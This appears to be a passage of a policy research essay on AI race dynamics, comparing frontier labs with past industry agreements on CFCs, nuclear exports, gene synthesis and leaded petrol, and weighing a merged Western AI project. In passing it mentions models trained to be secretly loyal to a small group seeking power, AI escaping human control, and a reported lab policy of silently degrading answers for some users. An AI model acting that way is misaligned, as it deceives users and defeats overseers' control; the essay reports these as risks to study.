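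Reputation works best when two strangers share an acquaintance who can vouch for them. In the same example, 92 percent of pairs share one in the profession of 1,000, but only 22 percent do in the profession of 10,000. To get back to 92 percent, each person in the larger profession would need to know about 160 others. These figures are too optimistic for both sizes because real contacts cluster within labs and specialities. Even so, growth should weaken reputation much faster than it slows the spread of a warning.

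The profession's small size also helps little if researchers at some important labs have few ties to the rest. The 2026 letter barely reached SpaceXAI, and its organisers addressed employees of American companies. Many of DeepSeek's researchers have studied and worked only in China, so they probably have few former colleagues at American labs. Those with experience abroad could pass a warning between Chinese and American labs, if their employers and governments let them.

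Independent institutes can provide some of the missing connections between labs, because their staff can talk to every lab without working for a competitor. This may work less well if safety researchers are scarce and the labs outbid everyone else for them, because the people best placed to connect rivals then come under one rival's confidentiality rules. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were outside OpenAI when they began their paper, but worked there by the time Balesni tried to turn the idea into commitments.

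## Did concentrated industries make past agreements on dangerous technology easier?

Having few producers has made some dangerous technologies easier to control, mainly because governments had fewer factories to watch. But it hasn't reliably made producers willing to accept control, and one of the most concentrated industries resisted it for half a century.

The best-documented success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had predicted that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

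### How few companies made CFCs

The number of CFC producers, like the number of AI contenders, depends on how one counts. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts the major producers at fewer than half a dozen. DuPont was the largest, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989) lists seven companies in the United States alone that made CFCs or halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals. After the Montreal Protocol, 13 producers from around the world founded joint programmes to test alternatives, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

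If those 13 had been the whole industry and DuPont had a quarter of it, the effective number of firms would have been at most about nine. The equivalent figure for the compute of five American AI developers is about 4.5, although that excludes all other developers.

The number of governments that had to agree was also small. In 1986 the European Community made about 50 percent of the reported output of the two main CFCs, and the United States made 32 percent. These figures leave out the Soviet Union and China, but these two negotiating parties evidently controlled most of the world's supply.

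### DuPont changes position

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for a decade. American consumers turned against CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the government banned most of them in 1978. European producers faced no such ban, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the American companies lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market. When American regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users to oppose them. The threat of regulation soon faded, and DuPont and its rivals stopped looking for alternatives.

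British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would thin the ozone layer significantly, and the company expected strict American rules unless it acted. It didn't want to face those rules while its foreign competitors escaped them. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) finds the same motive across the American industry. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFC growth, and in Falkner's account it single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front.

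The Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which was more than DuPont had asked for. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, told Grist in *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that DuPont and other American firms protested loudly that they had offered only a freeze. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more willing DuPont, which ultimately supported the cut because it was milder than the American law it feared. The threat of regulation is central to both accounts.

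DuPont went further in March 1988, announcing that it would stop making CFCs entirely, within days of a scientific panel reporting ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs fully by 2000, and later brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), annual production of the controlled chemicals fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010.

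### Were the substitutes ready?

Parson says the popular explanation that DuPont already had substitutes ready to sell is wrong. Dialogue Earth points out that the company patented a process for making HFC-134a, later the leading alternative, in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. But in 1979 DuPont had reported that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop, and in 1986 it had nothing to add because it had done no more research. Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives of ICI, DuPont's British rival.

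Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether companies had already invented substitutes for CFCs before the 1987 Montreal Protocol or developed them in response to it. She counted American patents that mention any of 14 possible substitutes. There were few before 1987. After the treaty, the number rose by about 400 percent relative to patents on a comparison group of industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone, or by about 135 percent under a different statistical method. The rise was gradual and became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped once, right after the signing.

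Chemists knew in 1987 which molecules might replace CFCs, but companies still had to make them cheaply, test them for toxicity and redesign equipment. DuPont could still expect to profit from the switch. CFCs had become a low-margin product that many firms could make. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times as much, and needed factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. Customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were legal, so only regulation could create the market.

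The higher price of CFC substitutes hardly mattered to most of the people who paid it. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18, or less than 4 percent. A few chemical companies stood to gain a lot from regulation, at a small cost to each of millions of buyers. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, found that regulation tends to be stable in such situations because the regulated companies lobby for it.

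### Penalties for staying outside

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members could not import the controlled chemicals from these countries from 1990, or export the chemicals to them from 1993. Members also had to ban imports from these countries of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and consider banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as televisions.

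These penalties reversed the usual incentive, in which outsiders gain more from staying out as others restrain themselves. Suppose a country sells equal numbers of refrigerators to 100 others. Staying out puts a tenth of those exports at risk if ten of the buyers have joined, and nine tenths if 90 have. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. All 197 eligible parties eventually ratified.

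Compliance has been good but not perfect. SESMAD, a Dartmouth College database of environmental cases, records no producer that has broken with the agreement, but DeSombre describes a thriving black market in the 1990s. In 2018 atmospheric scientists discovered that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect the gas in the atmosphere even though the producers had hidden their factories.

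### Did concentration matter?

Scholars disagree about how much the small number of producers contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success. Graham Epstein and colleagues note that past studies stress this factor, along with better science and available substitutes. They attribute the outcome to the interaction of many conditions and warn against drawing conclusions from one case. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that the industry resisted comparatively weakly because substitutes were available and the industry was small, which is different from having few firms. Some economists doubt that the treaty changed much, since countries may have agreed only to what they would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002) compares the emissions allowed under the treaty with those expected without cooperation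 and concludes that the treaty had a real effect.

Concentration most clearly helped with enforcement. A few dozen factories are much easier to watch than millions of refrigerators. McDonald explains that negotiators chose to regulate production and trade because the users who released most of the chemicals were too scattered to monitor.

Concentration also gave DuPont's decisions unusual weight. If a company with 1 percent of the market had endorsed a phase-out, governments might have ignored it. But the industry's earlier agreement had served to block regulation, and DuPont helped by breaking with its rivals. Claim 4 is that fewer rivals agree more easily on restraint, but here having one very large firm with its own interests may have helped more than having few firms.

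Some of the fastest progress in cutting CFC use came from a large group of companies that were not united. Falkner describes CFC users as too diverse to coordinate, but electronics manufacturers found other ways to clean circuit boards before the chemical industry had a replacement to sell them. World consumption of the CFC they used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

The treaty also made the industry more concentrated, which makes it harder to treat concentration as the cause. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, reports that the three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989, as the large companies moved into substitutes that the small ones couldn't afford to develop.

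### The same treaty, a different chemical

Gareau's comparison of CFCs with methyl bromide is the best available test, because the same treaty covers both. Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, and it also destroys ozone. Few companies made it, as with CFCs. Gareau names five that took part in the early discussions, from the United States, France and Israel. Cutting methyl bromide emissions was an unusually effective way to protect the ozone layer, since under certain conditions each 10 percent reduction helped as much as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years.

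Control of methyl bromide nevertheless stalled, because producers had no profitable replacement ready and the costs fell on a small, well-organised group. In 1991 the United States used almost 40 percent of the world's methyl bromide, and about half of that went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Growers and producers lobbied together. In 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty, and it then won exemptions that let its farmers keep using the chemical past the 2005 deadline. American strawberry growers were still getting exemptions a decade later.

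Applicants for a CFC exemption had to prove that society needed the product, whereas growers seeking one for methyl bromide could argue that a ban would disrupt their own market. Both chemicals had few producers, so the number of producers can't explain why the CFC phase-out ran ahead of schedule and the methyl bromide phase-out ran late. The difference in who stood to gain or lose explains it much better.

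### Small groups that acted first

Governments and companies have sometimes begun agreements with a small group of suppliers and added others later. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven countries then began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members.

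The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group while still building weapons against each other, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The group's small membership probably made it easier to agree on the first rules. But each government enforces the rules through its own export laws, and the group has no penalty for members that break them. The group also missed trade in parts rather than whole reactors. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan bought parts for enriching uranium from European companies, then sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The members added controls on equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses only in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

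The Missile Technology Control Regime also started with seven members in 1987, but all seven were allies: Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They agreed to restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts to build them. The regime helped stop the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. It now has 35 members, but North Korea never joined and sold missiles to several countries in the Middle East. China also remained outside, though it promised to follow some of the rules. The seven like-minded suppliers reached agreement quickly, partly because they left out the suppliers most likely to object.

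Five companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members check customers' identities and compare the sequences they order with those of dangerous viruses and bacteria. The consortium, which has since grown, estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

That coverage offers limited protection because a buyer looking for a dangerous sequence needs only one careless seller. By contrast, if companies with 80 percent of a polluting industry stop polluting, they remove most of the damage. Suppose ten DNA suppliers stay outside the consortium, and each has a 20 percent chance of filling a dangerous order. A buyer who tries all ten has an 89 percent chance of success. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised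 fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, including most of the consortium members tested. Screening also costs money and can delay honest orders, so members risk losing customers to companies that don't screen.

### When one firm's accident hurts the others

Companies may police their own industry if an accident at one of them damages them all. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes such efforts as collective action to improve a whole industry's reputation. The usual problem is that each company benefits from the shared reputation whether or not it does its part.

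American nuclear operators have come closest to solving the coordination problem. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They feared that another accident at any plant would close them all, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

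INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect every plant and rate it. It shows the ratings to the chief executives when they meet, so those with poorly rated plants have to face their peers. The utilities' shared insurer also charges more for plants with poor ratings. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, although federal regulation became stricter during that period.

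Peer pressure alone didn't always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators closed it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and senior executives left. The institute depended on a regulator that could shut a plant. It also benefited because most utilities had local monopolies and could help another company run its reactor safely without losing customers.

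The chemical industry had a similar reason to act after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The American chemical producers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required every member to sign it. The programme covered pollution, accident prevention and relations with local communities, but for its first decade it had no outside inspections or real penalties.

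*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with non-members, using data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. It adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Members polluted more than comparable companies, which suggests that companies with a bad record had the most to gain from a good label. Members also improved more slowly, which suggests that they could rely on the label instead of cleaning up.

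Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in a 2013 study that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants. They addressed the possibility that members would have done even worse without the programme, since companies weren't assigned to it at random.

INPO, with dozens of members, did better than Responsible Care, which had well over a hundred, but I doubt size was the main reason. INPO inspected its members and had the backing of an insurer and a regulator, while Responsible Care relied mostly on promises.

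### A concentrated industry that resisted

Leaded petrol is the clearest counterexample to the idea that concentration made agreement easier. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell a lead additive that stopped engines from knocking, and DuPont made much of the supply. Ethyl was effectively the only American seller for more than 20 years, so the industry was more concentrated than frontier AI is today.

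Workers at the plants soon began to die of lead poisoning. Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 but resumed them the next year after a government committee found no good reason for a ban. Companies with an interest in lead then paid for most of the research on its safety for about four decades. A single company could control the scientific debate more easily than a hundred companies could have.

Alcohol also prevented knocking, and engineers knew this in the 1920s. But nobody could patent alcohol, so Ethyl had no reason to switch. When the American government ordered reductions in lead in 1973, Ethyl sued, but it lost in 1976. Carmakers had more influence on the outcome. They needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet pollution laws. These carmakers included General Motors, which had sold its share in Ethyl in 1962. The United States banned leaded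 petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021. Innospec, one of the last producers, pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges over bribes to foreign officials that helped keep its lead additive on sale.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Producers | Substitutes | Detecting cheating | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Under 6 major, at least 13 in all; DuPont about 25% | Known but undeveloped; profitable for large firms | Fairly easy: few plants, gas measurable in the air | Governments, with trade bans | Almost complete phase-out |
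| Methyl bromide | At least 5 | Disputed; little profit for producers | Fairly easy | The same treaty, with exemptions | Phase-out about a decade late |
| Nuclear exports | 7 states at first, now 48 | None needed | Easy for reactors, hard for parts | Each member's export laws | Slowed the spread, with serious leaks |
| Missile exports | 7 states at first, now 35 | None needed | Moderate | Each member's export laws | Stopped some projects; outsiders kept selling |
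| DNA synthesis | 5 firms at first; members claim about 80% of capacity | None needed | Hard | Mainly the members | Patchy screening |
| Nuclear operators | All US operators, several dozen | None needed | Easy with inspections | Peers, insurer and regulator | Better safety record |
| Responsible Care | Well over 100 firms | Varied | Possible from emissions data | The association, without real penalties | Members did worse than non-members |
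| Leaded petrol | 1 US seller for over 20 years | Alcohol, which nobody could patent | Easy | Governments, from the 1970s | Decades of resistance, then a ban |

The number of producers doesn't predict which agreements succeeded. The leaded petrol industry had the fewest producers and resisted change the longest, while several dozen nuclear operators built a system that works. Success was more closely linked to whether producers could profit from the change and whether somebody could punish cheating.

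Eight cases are too few to show whether concentration made agreements easier, particularly since these are well known because something remarkable happened. The sample would miss an industry that quietly prevented any agreement from being proposed. Products that need huge factories have few producers, but those factories are also easy to find and usually stand in countries powerful enough to regulate them. Separating the effect of few producers from those of visible factories and strong governments would take many more cases.

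### Which of these conditions AI shares

Few developers are near the AI frontier, and the supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. Chips are the closest thing AI has to a CFC factory, because a regulator could track large shipments and data centres without watching every user. The comparison no longer holds once a developer releases a model's weights, because people can then copy the model at almost no cost, whereas every tonne of CFC had to be made in a factory.

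Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a better training method leaves no trace that other countries can measure.

AI labs have no equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes, a safer product that only they can make and that sells for more once the law bans the old one. The closest equivalent may be compulsory safety testing, which favours large developers but wouldn't slow them down much. The labs also have more to lose than the chemical companies did. CFCs made up about 0.5 percent of sales at Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on AI models.

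AI developers suffer from each other's accidents, as the hacking incidents of 2026 showed, so they share the nuclear operators' main reason for cooperating. But they lack the local monopolies and the regulator able to shut down a member that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work. Without local monopolies, a lab that helps a rival become safer may also be helping it win customers.

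The United States could use its control over chips to press other countries to join an AI agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade bans. China's growing chip industry would weaken that pressure over time. The United States would also have to accept limits on its own developers first, as it did with CFC spray cans nine years before the treaty.

The two supplier groups are a less hopeful precedent than their small size suggests. Seven governments could agree quickly because they were restricting what other countries could buy, and none of them had to give up its own reactors or missiles. Leading AI countries might agree just as quickly to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or small states, but that agreement would not limit their race with each other.

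## Would merging the field into one or two projects reduce racing?

Merging the American labs would probably reduce racing between them, but it could leave the race with China unchanged or make it worse. In Gan's model, a lab with no rivals can't lose the prize and bears all the danger it causes, so it is as willing to accept delay as several labs under a common rule. In the model's main scenario, merging three labs into one cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 percent, ignoring any extra speed from pooled chips. But if one equally strong foreign rival remained, the merged lab would still be racing, and most of that reduction would disappear.

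### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that having one project instead of several would reduce racing inside the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams within the project could still compete and governments could restrain separate projects through regulation. Competition can also improve safety. Competing labs have reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can recognise them.

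The effect of merging on security is unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to break into and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more tempting target, so it might face stronger attacks sooner. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase in number as a project grows, even if it is the only one. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project is more likely to protect model weights from ordinary thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

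Their main worry is concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to others. A small group could more easily train models to be secretly loyal to it and use them to seize control of the country. The project would probably also work more closely with the US government than any one of several projects could, which would remove another independent centre of power.

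Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. The guess depends partly on a low estimate of the danger from misaligned AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent, and somebody who puts it at 50 percent might accept much more concentrated power in return for less racing.

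They also assume that regulation could feasibly limit the harm from racing between Western labs, though they list this as one of the ways they could be wrong. That assumption has looked weaker since 2026, because the White House accord did not regulate the speed of development.

### When a larger lead allows more caution

The United States has less reason to race if it is further ahead of China. Pooling Western chips could therefore allow more caution later by speeding up American development now. In the original race model with public information, doubling the leader's advantage doubles the level of safety it can maintain, up to the maximum.

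But this works only if Chinese developers don't speed up by nearly as much. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so pooling the chips of three equal labs makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Suppose bureaucracy reduces that to 1.5 times, and Chinese developers start seven months behind. The table shows how long the American project could pause, after a year at the new pace, before Chinese developers caught up.

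| Chinese pace after the merger | Possible American pause after a year |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months |
| 1.25 times as fast | 8 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | Less than 5 months |

If Chinese developers sped up by more than about 32 percent, the merger would shorten the possible pause. The lead would shrink even if both sides sped up equally, because the Chinese developers would need less time to make the same progress.

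Forethought gives several reasons to expect a strong response from China. China might centralise its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. A project founded to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead. This seems the most serious problem with merging to gain time, because a lead provides that time only if someone is willing to use it to slow down.

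In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can use up its lead by waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. But a lead doesn't guarantee such caution, because in one version of the model the racing equilibrium remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

A larger American lead could also make the follower more reckless, though the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives this only weak support.

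Domestic mergers also wouldn't remove the main obstacle to restraining the international race, which is that no government has authority over both the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state but is much harder to apply between states. It warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the two countries as players who each fear that the other will move first and can keep racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

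### Is there a race with China to win?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that "race" is the wrong description because a race has a finish line, and countries can keep improving military and commercial AI indefinitely. A temporary lead would become a lasting victory only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. Few politicians who talk about winning propose this openly.

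Arbel and Tokson also argue that moving faster can help rivals catch up. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but releasing it showed that reasoning models were worth building, and DeepSeek had one of its own within four months. If new knowledge spreads this easily, a merged American project would gain less of a lead than the table suggests. They concede that manufacturers of stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have kept leads for decades, but those leads depend on factories and practical experience that are harder to copy than software.

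Talk of a race may also help create one. Each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds by investing more. A single national project would probably strengthen the impression of hostility, particularly if its founders justified it as a way to beat China.

The best reply is that AI able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which makes a permanent lead harder to dismiss, although faster progress at one lab doesn't prove that its lead will keep growing.

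Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even a self-interested country shouldn't race, because the case for racing understates the risks, overstates the benefits and neglects the alternatives. Much depends on the risks. In the two-lab example at the start, racing gained a lab 3 points and lost it 2 through shared damage. If its share of the damage were 4 points, it would do better to pace whatever its rival did. Two governments that believed racing on AI would harm them this much wouldn't need a merger or a treaty to hold back.

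### Four routes to a smaller field

Rising costs might force companies to combine. A contributor to the forum discussion *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* thought a field of about a dozen major companies was unstable, while another replied that companies might stop scaling up or raise the money without merging. Forethought points out that high costs don't necessarily leave room for only one project. If a project costs $100 billion and the market brings in $250 billion, two equal projects can each cover their costs. Competition law also discourages companies from merging into a monopoly.

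In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, consolidation lowers risk by moving part of a fixed pool of resources from speed to safety. In Polborn's earlier model, however, risk is highest with two competitors, so a merger that stops at two projects would increase it.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the original race model, stepping aside would help most if OpenAI were the runner-up, because its exit would widen the leader's advantage.

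The promise still formally exists, but it looks weak. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required the new for-profit company to use the Charter's principles (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewal of the promise, but notes that the promise won't be legally binding unless the company puts it in its certificate of incorporation, which the company hasn't done.

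Desmarais (2026) observes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI's newer principles leave out the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

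The Charter also doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious or close enough to success, so in practice OpenAI's leaders would judge whether their main competitor deserved their help. Because Anthropic and OpenAI share first place, each could claim that the other wasn't clearly going to succeed first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that a government-funded project that puts safety before speed can sometimes lower the risk. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar project.

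A new government project would add a contender unless the government also closed or absorbed the private labs. It would also be expensive, because a project that starts far behind the leaders has little chance of reaching AGI first unless it catches up. Konwinski, who wants a large open research commons, concedes that even a well-funded one couldn't match the biggest labs' budgets. He hopes it would find safety methods and model designs that those labs overlook. Such findings would be useful but wouldn't put much competitive pressure on the labs.

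**Limits on resources.** Governments could restrict chips or other inputs until fewer developers can compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that such limits delay AGI but can make it more dangerous when few firms are competing, because those firms would have spent some of the lost resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This would give the chosen firms public money and protection from new rivals, so the government would need a strong reason to trust them.

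### The case for more contenders

Rival labs have the expertise to check each other's safety claims and a motive to find mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, but rivals can also refuse such tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes another attempt, which collapsed after reaching the contract stage, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Independent evaluators could do much of the same work for a single project if it gave them access and couldn't dismiss them for unwelcome findings.

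Several labs can also try different safety methods, so a mistake in one method needn't affect them all. Suppose a single project's method has a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw. If three labs use different methods, each with the same independent chance of a flaw, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 49 percent. Having three labs is therefore safer if they can notice a failure and switch to a method that works, but more dangerous if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

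Much of the disagreement about centralisation is about which of these cases fits AI better. Experiments with today's models probably resemble the first, since labs have survived failures and learned from them. A system able to escape human control permanently would resemble the second. This suggests that the argument for having several contenders weakens as AI becomes more dangerous, unless the contenders share a rule about when to stop.

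A single project could also pause without negotiating with anybody, but if its leaders wrongly decided to continue, there would be no rival at the frontier to set a better example. Konwinski describes how Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models, then reversed it after researchers objected. Customers could also have switched to another lab, which would be impossible if only one existed.

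Competition also limits the power of any one developer. OpenAI made this argument in November 2026 while calling for shared limits on superintelligence. OpenAI has a commercial interest in opposing a state monopoly, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. However, power split among five companies is still concentrated, and all five might support a government that abused its own power. More contenders are a better safeguard if they answer to different owners and governments.

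### Scarcity can't set conditions

If a shortage of researchers or chips shrinks the field, the companies that secured them first survive. Nobody chose those companies for their caution or required them to accept oversight in return for their position. The field can also grow again when a few researchers leave to start a company. By contrast, a government that creates a single project or approves a merger can decide who takes part and on what conditions.

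Forethought suggests limiting a central project to pretraining and safety testing, and requiring it to share near-frontier models with many private companies that would adapt and sell them. Another option is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model, which could slow development without creating a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

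OpenAI's restructuring is a small example of how governments can use their power to approve a deal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. One preserved the controlling nonprofit's committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, according to Not For Private Gain. Regulators can also impose rules on companies that have benefited from scarcity, but they lack this bargaining power when there is no deal to approve.

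Formal oversight may still fail if the people who provide it aren't independent. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors were also directors of the company they oversee. A single national project would need much stronger separation, because the public couldn't turn to a competitor if the overseers failed to restrain it.
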